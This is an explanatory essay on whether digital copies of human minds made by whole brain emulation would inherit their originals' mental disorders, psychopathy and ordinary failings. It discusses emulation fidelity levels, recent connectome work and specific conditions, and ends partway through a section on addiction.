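# Would digital copies of human minds inherit human flaws, and what does that mean for safety?

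## What is a digital copy of a mind, and what would count as a flaw in it?

A mind copy is a digital system meant to reproduce the mind of a particular person, called the original. Nobody has copied a human mind, and the largest brain researchers have fully mapped is a fruit fly's. Claims about how human copies would behave therefore rest on definitions, what doctors know about living patients, and small models.

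In a hypothetical case, a laboratory scans the brain of a woman who loses her temper easily and has had two episodes of depression but is currently well. It builds a model from the scan and runs it. The copy may later become depressed, as she did, and it may shout at the staff. If it never does either, the staff could take that as good news or as a sign that they copied her badly. The right interpretation depends on the kind of copy they made and on what they mean by a flaw.

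### Scan, model, run

The method with the most detailed plan is whole brain emulation, or emulation for short. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, describes it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the brain did.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. After death, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section and marks the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, and people correct the software's mistakes.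 The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain.

To simulate a brain from its wiring diagram, a modeller must add rules for how the neurons respond. The connectome records how many contacts join two cells, but it leaves out the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of the neurons, among other things (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The modeller must measure these some other way, infer them, or assume them. If the woman's temper depends partly on those quantities, the copy will reproduce that part only as accurately as the modeller estimated them.

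In the last step, a computer runs the model, updating the state of every neuron from moment to moment, while a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment provide sensory input.

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan requires little understanding of the mind. They hypothesise that a complete database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change, would be enough to emulate it, even if nobody knew why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. If they are right, a laboratory could reproduce a person's depression without knowing what depression is or being able to point to it in the model.

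### Copying the conduct or copying its causes

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. In their strict version of the distinction, a system is in some state x(t) at each moment. A rule f takes that state and the current inputs I and gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g gives the visible output, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with state X(t) and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one matching of the two systems' states.

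So a program that follows the instruction "when insulted, shout" could simulate the woman's temper quite well in familiar company. An emulation would shout because its model of her brain went through the same process as her brain did. The difference shows in situations nobody anticipated. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Such models are behavioural copies, which learn from a person's words or choices rather than from a brain scan, and they raise problems of their own.

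Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge a problem with the strict definition. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until the two histories are unrelated, and as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so no model of a brain could match its original indefinitely. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then follows a course that the original might have followed, though perhaps not the one she did follow. To test for an inherited flaw, the staff would therefore need to compare how often the woman and the copy each shout, and at what, because one occasion when the copy stayed calm and she would have shouted would prove little.

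### Levels of success

Whether an emulation counts as a success depends on how demanding the standard is. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the standards in levels. The lowest cover an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database combining them. Level 3 requires only brain-like activity, such as the patterns of sleep and waking. The table lists the higher levels and what each would probably mean for the woman in the example.

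| Level | What the emulation must achieve | What that would mean for her copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning | It might become depressed as any human being might, but nothing in it is specifically hers |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of the original brain than of any other; most of the original's memories and skills | Her own liability to depression, and her own temper, come into question |
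| 6a. Person emulation | Filling a particular social role; at the limit, people who know her cannot tell its responses from hers | Her friends would recognise the temper |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's | A depressed copy would suffer |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being the same person as the original, or a surviving continuation of her | Before the scan, she has a selfish reason to care whether the copy will be depressed |

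Level 5 matters most for inherited flaws, but its wording is loose. A copy can resemble the woman's brain more than anyone else's and still lack whatever made her prone to depression, or have a fault she never had. The definition also refers to one particular "fully functioning" brain, so it is unclear what counts as success when the original brain was disordered. Judging such a copy requires a further concept, fidelity, which is how closely the copy matches its original in the respects that matter for thought and conduct. The same copy can match its original closely in memory but poorly in mood.

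Sandberg and Bostrom set levels 6a to 6c aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and say it is not obvious how they relate to the lower levels. The distinctions between the levels are still useful for thinking about safety. The danger a copy poses to other people depends on what it does, so levels 5 and 6a are enough for that danger to arise. Whether anyone can harm the copy by making it miserable depends on level 6b.

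### What the plan takes for granted

Physicalism is the view that everything about a person, including the mind, depends on physical facts. Sandberg and Bostrom call it a convenient but not necessary assumption, since some non-physicalist theories also allow a mind to appear in an emulation. Multiple realisability is the more specific view that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, such as cells and silicon. Level 6b requires it. Someone who rejects it can still accept that an emulation would talk and act like the original, because the levels up to 6a don't require strong metaphysical assumptions. They should therefore still worry about how an angry copy might act, even though they need not believe that a copy can suffer.

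Computability is the assumption that a computer can in principle calculate whatever the brain does, or at least whatever affects behaviour. A related assumption, scale separation, is that the particulars stop mattering below some level of detail, as the exact currents in a chip stop mattering once one knows its logical operations. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. An experiment they cite gives some reason for doubt, since stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside them. John Fiala, one of the participants, thought the spiking network was a bare minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain.

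The plan also assumes that simulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of comments by six researchers at MIT, Caitlin Lienkaemper objects that she is her body as much as she is her thoughts. Her objection is mainly about what makes a life meaningful, so it counts against level 6c more than against a copy that behaves like its original. Hormones are a bigger problem for the plan. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says that any viable emulation must model them, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires. If the woman is short-tempered mostly when she is hungry or has slept badly, her copy's behaviour will depend on the signals about food and sleep that it gets from the simulated body.

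### Four kinds of flaw

People who ask whether copies would inherit human flaws tend to have several kinds of flaw in mind. These differ in who suffers and who decides that something is wrong.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5) defines a mental disorder as a clinically significant disturbance of thought, emotion or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction. It does not count an expectable response to a common loss, such as grief at a death, as a disorder. That exclusion would be difficult to apply to a copy. A copy that learns that its original is dead, and that it now lives in a data centre, might be distressed for months, and no clinician has experience of how much distress to expect. A disorder must also be distinguished from a propensity, which is the disposition to develop the disorder under certain conditions. The woman in the example has no depression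 on the day of the scan, but she may pass on a propensity to it. Whether a faithful copy must carry that propensity is a separate question.

Antisocial personality needs its own heading because most of the harm falls on other people. Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. It comes in degrees. On the instrument researchers use most, Robert Hare's revised checklist, an assessor scores twenty items from 0 to 2, and the cutoff for calling someone a psychopath is a convention. Psychopathy is not a diagnosis in DSM-5. The nearest diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which is based heavily on a record of conduct such as deceit, aggression and lawbreaking. The two only partly overlap, and a callous, manipulative person who has stayed out of trouble may not meet the criteria for the disorder. A laboratory that screened volunteers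 for copying by diagnosis or criminal record could therefore miss such a person.

Deviance means departing from a society's norms, and those norms have often been wrong. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed a disease, "drapetomania", to explain why enslaved people ran away. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. DSM-5 states that political, religious or sexual deviance is not a disorder unless it results from a dysfunction in the individual. A copy would give people many new chances to mistake deviance for a disorder. It might keep strange hours, prefer the company of other copies, or refuse the work its owners had planned for it, and none of that would show that anything in it was broken. A copy could even become deviant without changing, if it ran for fifty years while the norms around it shifted.

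Other flaws are ordinary failings, such as bias, a bad temper, vanity or a willingness to take bribes. Nearly everyone has some of them, and they don't call for a diagnosis. The woman's temper belongs in this group, unless her outbursts are so frequent and destructive that a psychiatrist would diagnose an impulse-control disorder. These failings are an important part of the problem. An official with no mental disorder can sell favours, and a copy of that official would presumably still want things that other people could offer, even if it wanted computing time and company instead of money.

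### Three meanings of "infallible"

The objection that a copy would not make mistakes because it runs on a computer rests on confusing three different properties.

A program can execute correctly, behave predictably or make the right judgements, and none of these guarantees either of the others. Correct execution means that the machine carries out every step as the code specifies, so a computer that ran the woman's emulation without error would faithfully reproduce her outbursts. A deterministic program always gives the same output from the same starting state and input, but it can still be unpredictable if the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. Predictable judgements can also be wrong, as when a judge always rules for his friends. Good engineering can guarantee only correct execution, which of the three has the least bearing on whether a copy is depressed, cruel or corrupt.

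### How far emulation has come

Present emulations are very far from the woman in the example, and the bottleneck is data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, cell by cell. The nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have had that worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still cannot emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. Schons stresses that the worm thrashes about too much under the microscope for anyone to record it properly. Both explanations can be true, and both imply that emulation requires more than a wiring diagram.

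Most of the recent excitement concerns the fruit fly. In 2024 a consortium completed the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and a group at Berkeley turned it into a working model. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the model takes its pattern of connections and the number of contacts from the map. Another piece of software predicted the type of each synapse, and every neuron in the model has the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Even so, when the researchers fed a signal into the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Some, but not all, of the model's predictions held up in live flies.

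In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced the result on social media. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% behaviour accuracy for it. The video shows a fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only issued commands such as "go forward" or "groom", through a few neurons that the engineers had picked by hand, and that ready-made controllers in the body model produced the movements. A three-line script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Preserving Hope also notes that the company's own technical account was far more careful than the announcement.

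The episode suggests that behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a human copy is accurate. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that a body model with built-in skills masks errors in the brain model behind it, so that even random signals can produce fly-like behaviour. If engineers added similar layers to a human copy, it might seem calmer than the original for reasons unrelated to its brain model. The foundation therefore wants tests of internal activity as well as behaviour. It also considers a model without an individual's memories or synaptic strengths to be a generic model, not an upload.

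In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a larger map, covering the complete brain and central nervous system of a male fly. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, puts it at over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Unlike Eon's model, it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Within days, programmers were using the map to play video games. Mineault examined how these stunts worked and found that in most of those whose code he could find, the connectome did not carry the full path from sensation to movement, and he concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

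The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has reconstructed densely is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports models of particular regions, including one with 230,000 neurons, compared with about 70 million in the entire brain. The McGovern Institute estimates that a full map of the mouse brain is 10 to 15 years away, while Schons thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million if new methods of labelling and tracing neurons work as well as hoped.

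Researchers can run simulations as large as the human brain, but they have hardly any data to put in them. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. As Schons explains, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the team, at a resolution far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. A team at Jülich in Germany has since shown that its supercomputer can run a network on the scale of the human cerebral cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny's objection that matching the brain's size does not make a network a simulation of the brain. The largest sample of human tissue with its synapses mapped is also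 about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Schons guesses that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he says he may be off by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because their builders will have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps in the data from any one brain. Such a system would belong at level 4. It might be capable of depression, but it would not have inherited any particular person's depression. A copy with this woman's history and temper would have to wait for a more difficult technology.

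## Must a faithful copy inherit the capacity for mental disorder?

The harder technology would emulate one particular person. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (2023), the philosopher Roman Krzanowski and the psychiatrist Jacob Krzanowski argue that such an emulation would be capable of mental illness because the brain it copies is. They admit that this may seem obvious, but they found no one who had spelled it out, and they think it matters because emulations could one day work as teachers, managers or political leaders.

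### The argument and its restrictions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain carries out every mental function.
2. The human brain has a propensity for mental disorder.
3. By definition, an emulation replicates the brain's functions.
4. So an emulation has the same propensity for mental disorder as the original brain.

The first premise is a form of physicalism. Krzanowski and Krzanowski support the second by pointing out how common mental disorders are. They take the third from Sandberg and Bostrom, who describe an emulation as a one-to-one model of brain function.

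The argument applies only to individual brain emulations (level 5) and above, and only to copies of healthy people. It excludes anyone with a diagnosed disorder because an exact copy of a disordered brain would obviously be disordered too. It also excludes faults that engineers might introduce while building the copy.

If a doctor diagnosed the two past episodes of depression in the woman with the bad temper, the restriction seems to exclude her. But the reason for the restriction doesn't apply to her, since she is well on the day of the scan and her copy would start out well. Her case is arguably the most interesting kind, because there is already evidence that she is prone to a particular illness.

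The argument also depends on a more faithful copy than level 5 guarantees, since a copy could meet the level 5 criterion and still lack the woman's vulnerability to depression. Krzanowski and Krzanowski describe a level 5 emulation as having all the characteristics of the original brain, and they take the requirement of subjective mental states in their third premise from level 6b. Their conclusion therefore holds for an ideal copy.

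### Does copying functions copy dysfunctions?

The word "function" in the third premise has two meanings, and the argument works with only one of them.

An organ's functions can mean the things it is for. Fagerberg (2022), in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*, uses an evolutionary version of this idea. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and a heart that cannot pump is dysfunctional. Fear is a function of the brain for the same reason. A machine that replicated the brain's functions in this sense would not need to reproduce the brain's breakdowns, just as an artificial heart need not reproduce heart attacks. On this reading, it does not follow that a faithful copy must inherit the capacity for mental disorder.

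"Function" can also mean how the brain works, that is, which state follows from which, given the inputs. The argument succeeds on this reading, because Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation by its internal causal dynamics, so it copies function in this second sense. The same rules take the woman's brain from one moment to the next whether she is getting better or worse. If a month of bad sleep and bad news would make her depressed, a copy that follows those rules would become depressed after the same month.

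It is less clear that the copy's condition would count as a disorder. Fagerberg extends her account to artefacts, whose functions depend on what their designers selected them to do. If a laboratory set out to reproduce the woman exactly, the copy should become depressed whenever she would, so a depressed copy would be working as designed. One could reply that the copied circuits keep the functions that evolution gave the originals. Either way, the classification would not change how the copy behaves or how much it suffers, if it can suffer.

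Some philosophers compare mental disorders to software bugs. In an example that Fagerberg takes from David Papineau, a word processor deletes text whenever the user tries to double-space it, although every circuit works properly. Papineau thinks a mind could likewise malfunction in a healthy brain. Fagerberg disagrees. She argues that engineers design circuits and word processors separately, whereas mind and brain share a single history of selection, so when a mental function fails, a brain function has failed too. A digital copy would reintroduce the separation, because engineers don't design processors to regulate mood. An emulated brain could therefore be severely depressed while the computer running it worked properly.

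Jefferson (2018), in *What does it take to be a brain disorder?*, doubts that every mental disorder must also be a brain disorder. Different brains might produce the same disorder in different ways, with no abnormality common to all the patients. Krzanowski and Krzanowski treat the two as the same, but their argument doesn't depend on this. An emulation copies the whole organisation of the brain, including whatever makes the person ill, even if no one can identify the faulty part. Jefferson's doubt is a bigger problem for a laboratory that hopes to find the fault in the scan and leave it out.

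### Population rates and one person's risk

The second premise is about "the human brain", but the conclusion is about "the original brain". We can't infer much about how easily this woman could become depressed or psychotic, or which illness she would get, from the fact that humans in general can. A generic emulation at level 4 would have the general capacity. To support a conclusion about her copy, the second premise must be that her brain has a certain propensity to certain disorders in certain circumstances.

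A person's risk of developing a disorder over some period depends on their brain and their circumstances. A population rate is the average of that risk across everyone, while a copy's risk is specific to one brain in one new set of circumstances. An average of 50% could mean that everyone has an even chance, or that half the population is certain to fall ill and the other half is immune.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite figures showing that 21% of US adults experienced mental illness in 2020, and that 5.6% were seriously ill. These figures include people who had been ill for decades, so they don't measure the chance that a healthy adult will fall ill within a year. A lifetime estimate is closer to what Krzanowski and Krzanowski need. In *Age of onset and cumulative risk of mental disorders*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) used interviews with 156,331 adults in 29 countries to estimate the risk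 of developing at least one of 13 disorders by age 75 at 46.4% for men and 53.1% for women. These are projections, and under 30% of the people interviewed had already had a disorder.

Other methods give much higher figures. *Lifetime incidence and age of onset of mental disorders*, a Finnish registry study, cites a New Zealand birth cohort in which 86% had had a disorder by age 45, and a Danish study of medical records and prescriptions that estimated 82.6% by age 100. Surveys ask people to remember episodes from long ago, which may explain part of the gap. The higher figures strengthen the second premise as a claim about the species, since they suggest that nearly everyone has the capacity for disorder, but they don't give the risk for one scanned person.

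That risk changes considerably with age. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide*, a meta-analysis of 192 studies, found that 48.4% of people with a mental disorder had their first before 18 and 62.5% before 25. In the survey by McGrath and colleagues, three quarters of the women who develop a disorder have done so by 36. They make up about 40% of all women, and about another 13% develop their first disorder later. So a woman who reaches 36 with no history of disorder has roughly a 22% chance (13 out of the remaining 60) of a first one before 75, less than half the figure for all women. The woman in the example has had two episodes of depression, which are better evidence of her risk than any of these numbers. None of the surveys covers a period as long as the two hundred years a copy might run.

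### A propensity without its triggers

A copy would live in very different circumstances from its original, so it might never encounter what would have made the original ill. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) attributes human disorders to mixtures of genetics, mistreatment in childhood, bullying, trauma, brain injury and infection. Genes and childhood, however, would have shaped the brain before the scan, and the copy would remember old traumas. It could not catch encephalitis, because it would have no tissue to infect, but people could still bully it and it could be lonely.

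A propensity can remain after its triggers are removed. A wine glass packed in foam is much less likely to break, but it is just as fragile. If the laboratory gives the copy a calm life and it stays well, it may still have the woman's propensity for mental disorder, and the laboratory would find out only when the calm ended.

The analogy fails if part of the propensity lies outside the brain. If the woman's low moods depend on her thyroid, and the simulated body has a standard, healthy thyroid, the copy lacks something that made her prone to depression. Her doctor might consider that an improvement, but the copy would be less faithful to the original, and Krzanowski and Krzanowski's argument would no longer cover that part of her illness.

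Removing every propensity this way would be hard because some disorders may come from ordinary learning. Fagerberg mentions phobias and obsessive-compulsive disorder as possible examples, and cites Little Albert, an infant whom two psychologists conditioned in 1920 to fear rats and other furry things. An emulation that learns as people do could presumably acquire a fear the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation must capture changes in the brain over time, so engineers could not switch off learning and still claim a faithful copy.

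### How much of this is in the definition?

If an emulation behaves as the original would in the same circumstances, and the original would become depressed in some of them, then the emulation would too. Krzanowski and Krzanowski call this argument sound, but add that it would be unsound if nobody ever managed to build an emulation. That concession seems unnecessary, because a statement about what a faithful copy would be like can be true even if no copy is ever made. It would be a much more serious problem for the argument if the first premise were false and an emulation did not behave as the original would.

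Although this argument follows from a definition, it is still useful because it shows that no company could truthfully promise a perfect copy of a customer that can never become depressed. A company offering a copy that can never become depressed would have to say where it differs from the customer and what else the difference affects. The argument can't be used to predict how an actual machine will behave, because that depends on how faithful the machine is, and the definition assumes that it is faithful.

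### If the mind is more than the brain

Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention one objection to their first premise but do not pursue it. On embodied accounts of mind, the body does part of the thinking. Movement, for example, is part of cognition as well as an aid to it. According to the related extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, objects such as a phone can also be part of someone's mind. If either view is right, copying every function of the brain would leave out some functions of the mind.

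The philosopher Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, considers embodiment a small obstacle to emulation, although he is sceptical of the project for other reasons. He thinks embodiment restricts the surroundings in which a copy can run. The copy needs something like senses and limbs, and objects to interact with, but he thinks anyone who could emulate a whole brain could surely supply those. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation must include the entire body.

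If the objection is right, a copy's faults and strengths would come from its brain, body and surroundings together, so the same brain model could turn out differently in two different simulated bodies. A man whose depression comes largely from chronic back pain might lose it in a body without the pain. A woman who keeps her temper by going for a run or phoning her sister might lose her self-control if she could no longer run or call her. Embodied accounts therefore give no general reason to expect a copy to be healthier than its original.

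### Mandelbaum's doubts

Mandelbaum mainly argues that a wiring diagram of the brain is not enough to reproduce a mind. The diagram omits serotonin, dopamine and many other substances that change how neurons respond, as well as hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals affect every neuron and synapse. Common antidepressants act on serotonin without changing the wiring, and testosterone, cortisol and serotonin all help to predict aggression. A copy made from wiring alone might therefore be sluggish even if the original was energetic. Mandelbaum expects uploads to lack the "depths, and depravities of everyday life" along with the rest of human feeling.

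That is close to the opposite of what Krzanowski and Krzanowski conclude, but their argument is about faithful copies, and a model that lacked the woman's brain chemistry would not be faithful in the sense they require. Advocates of emulation also generally propose to copy more than the wiring. Some models that Sandberg and Bostrom consider track the concentrations of neurotransmitters. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of the brain partly in terms of ion concentrations and receptor densities. Mandelbaum anticipates this answer and replies that each finer level of detail needs more data and puts emulation further off, which seems right. In the meantime, a laboratory that filled in missing chemistry with average values would get a copy with a partly average temperament, which might be better or worse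 than the original's.

His second, deeper doubt concerns consciousness. Two of the main theories define a conscious state by what it does. One says a state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, and the other says it is conscious when it is available to many processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. Software could presumably meet either condition. The philosopher Ned Block defends a biological theory, on which consciousness depends on the particular machinery of living neurons. He appeals to experiments in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. They can report three or four letters from any row the experimenter points to afterwards, but only three or four in total if nobody points. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve, and so that consciousness is more than availability for report. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is a serious possibility.

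If it is true, emulations feel nothing. Mandelbaum suspects that they would also want nothing, because desire seems to involve feeling, and perhaps believe nothing. They would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. Such a copy could not suffer from depression or be cruel in the ordinary sense.

The weak step in Mandelbaum's argument is from no feeling to no motivation. If the model correctly computes how each neuron responds to the others, including the neurons that move the mouth, then the simulated mouth will shout when the woman would have shouted, whether or not anything feels angry. To avoid this conclusion, Mandelbaum would need feeling to affect behaviour in some way that a correct model of the neurons misses, and the biological theory as he describes it includes no such effect. His inference is more plausible for copies made from wiring alone, which lack the chemistry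 of motivation. But even if the biological theory is true, an accurate emulation would be about as dangerous to other people as it would be if it had feelings.

### Psychopathy, bad temper and conscience

The argument applies to any trait that depends on how a person's brain works, including mental disorder. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, assumes that an emulation inherits the traits of its original and that its own experiences then shape it further.

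For psychopathy, the premise has to be about the particular person being copied. Nearly anyone could plausibly become depressed, but it is far less plausible that nearly any adult could become a psychopath, so a copy of an ordinary person gives little cause for concern about psychopathy. A copy of a psychopath, however, would be callous from its first moment. Copying only healthy people would not necessarily exclude psychopaths, because they may have no diagnosis.

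A brain scan alone might not show that a psychopath has a disorder. Researchers have found that the amygdala, a region involved in fear, is underactive in psychopaths. Jefferson points out that they call this a dysfunction because of the emotional impairments that go with it. An engineer who saw only the brain would see a difference, but would need to know about the person's emotional life to call it a fault. The emulation would reproduce the difference whether or not it was considered a fault.

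Ordinary failings carry over in the same way, usually as dispositions that show only in certain situations. An official who would take a large enough bribe if the risk were small enough has that disposition even when nobody offers him one, and his copy would have it too.

But conscience depends on the brain too, and so do patience, shame and the ability to stop halfway through an angry sentence. If the woman usually apologises after shouting, a faithful copy would usually apologise. If the argument shows that a copy would inherit the original's dangerous traits, it also shows that the copy would inherit the original's restraint. By itself, it supports only the conclusion that a faithful copy would be about as safe as its original in the same situation. Restraint also depends on circumstances, as greed does. Some officials stay honest mainly because a colleague would notice if they didn't,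 and a copy of one of them, working alone in a data centre, might have no such colleague.

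## Which disorders and traits would a brain scan carry over?

An emulation can inherit only what the scan records and the model reproduces. Doctors know roughly where the cause of many illnesses lies, and often it is outside the brain's wiring, in the chemistry of the cells, in another organ, or in the patient's ongoing circumstances. Any prediction about a particular illness is inferred from living patients and holds only if the emulation is otherwise accurate.

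Whether a copy inherits an illness depends more on what sustains the illness than on what started it. A soldier can still have post-traumatic stress forty years after a war because the war changed his brain, and a scan would record that change. A woman with an underactive thyroid gland may feel low until she takes the missing hormone, but a scan of her brain would not include the gland.

### Psychosis caused by antibodies

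NMDA receptors are proteins on the surface of neurons that respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal. In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the patient's own antibodies attack these receptors. According to *Spatial and temporal boundaries of NMDA receptor hypofunction leading to schizophrenia*, the first symptoms are psychiatric in about 65% of adults with the disease, and most patients are first seen by psychiatric services. The symptoms can include hallucinations, delusions and mania, so a doctor who didn't test for the antibodies could easily suspect schizophrenia.

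*N-methyl-D-aspartate receptor hypofunction* explains that the antibodies bind receptors to one another, and the neuron then draws them inside. *The Role of Glutamate Receptors in Epilepsy* summarises experiments in which patients' antibodies weakened the currents through NMDA receptors but did not change the number of synapses or the other glutamate receptors. A wiring diagram of the brain might therefore look much the same during the illness as before it.

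The loss of receptors is also reversible. *NMDA and AMPA Receptor Autoantibodies in Brain Disorders* describes cultured neurons whose receptors returned after researchers removed the antibodies. Patients often improve as their antibody levels fall. *In vitro neuronal network activity in NMDA receptor encephalitis* reports that about 75% of treated patients recover completely or keep only mild deficits.

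Suppose a laboratory scans a man at the height of such a psychosis. If it works from a wiring diagram and gives every synapse a typical number of receptors, the copy should be free of the psychosis from the start. If it also counts the receptors at each synapse, it would reproduce the shortage of receptors. A copy whose receptor counts were then held constant would stay psychotic, and the usual treatments would not help because they remove or suppress antibodies, which the copy would not have. If the model also simulated how neurons replace their receptors, the copy would probably recover, as the cultured neurons did, though nobody knows how long that would take.

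The worst result here comes from a model with enough detail to include the damage but too little to let it heal, so a more detailed scan doesn't always produce a sicker copy or a healthier one. The copy might also remember the psychosis, including anything the man came to believe during it. In patients who remain severely disabled after treatment, the disease has presumably done lasting harm, which a copy would keep.

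### A gland outside the scan

If an underactive thyroid caused both depressions in the woman with the bad temper, a simulated body with a healthy thyroid should protect her copy from more depressions of that kind. But the engineers would still have to choose a hormone level. The copy would probably become depressed if they used the level from a blood test taken during one of her depressions, and it would have a severe deficiency if they left the hormone out.

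If the patient was depressed when scanned, a healthy level of thyroid hormone might not make the copy feel better at once. The hormone works largely by changing which genes a cell switches on, so months of shortage change the brain's chemistry, and a sufficiently detailed scan would record the change. A long depression also leaves memories and habits. If the patient had stopped seeing her friends and come to think of herself as a failure, the copy would start with the same opinion of itself, even with a healthy thyroid.

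### Schizophrenia and identical twins

Schizophrenia is a harder case because nobody knows which feature of a patient's brain a scan would have to capture to reproduce it. Researchers long regarded disturbed dopamine signalling as the main cause, and some now cite patients with anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis as evidence that underactive NMDA receptors are involved. A complete emulation would include the relevant feature anyway, so the copy would be ill from the start, but nobody can predict whether a copy built from a wiring diagram alone would be.

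A scan could carry over a disorder that medication is controlling. Most antipsychotic drugs work at least partly by blocking dopamine receptors, and a patient may have been well for years because he takes one every day. Unless the model of his brain includes the drug's effect, his copy could relapse, even if he had no symptoms when he was scanned.

Identical twins are the closest natural equivalent of a copied person, though only a rough one. *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms* reports that when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other has it in about 33% of cases, compared with 7% for fraternal twins. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* gives older estimates of 41% to 65% for identical twins and 0% to 28% for fraternal twins. All of these figures indicate that genes matter a great deal, but that a person can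 share all of a patient's genes and stay well.

The same review describes a study by Kringlen and Cramer of pairs of identical twins in which only one twin was ill. The healthy twins' children had about the same risk of schizophrenic disorders as the ill twins' children, so the healthy twins had apparently passed on a propensity that never made them ill.

A faithful copy of a patient with schizophrenia would also have schizophrenia, so the 33% figure for twins is not the chance that a copy would have it. Twins start from the same genome, and often the same womb and home, but each grows a separate brain. An emulation starts from the adult brain, after genes, upbringing and chance have all had their effects. If only one twin were ill, a faithful copy of the other would start out well. The twin figures do show how poorly a copied genome would predict a person's mental health.

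By a rough estimate, a genome holds far less information than a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it fits into 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to takes 37 bits per synapse, or about 460 terabytes in total, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because much of the wiring follows regular patterns that a shorter description could capture. The estimate also leaves out the strengths of the synapses, which probably store most of what a person has learned. A clone of the woman would have her genes and perhaps some of her temper, but would not have lived through her two depressions.

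### Addiction and post-traumatic stress

Both of these conditions depend heavily on learning. The end of a meal can make a smoker crave a cigarette because one has followed thousands of meals, and this kind of learning changes synapses. Some people have also recovered from addiction after brain lesions. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) re-examined a set of these lesions and disputed the maps that earlier researchers had drawn from such lesions. But the recoveries alone suggest that what keeps an addiction going is at least partly in the brain, where a scan could capture it.

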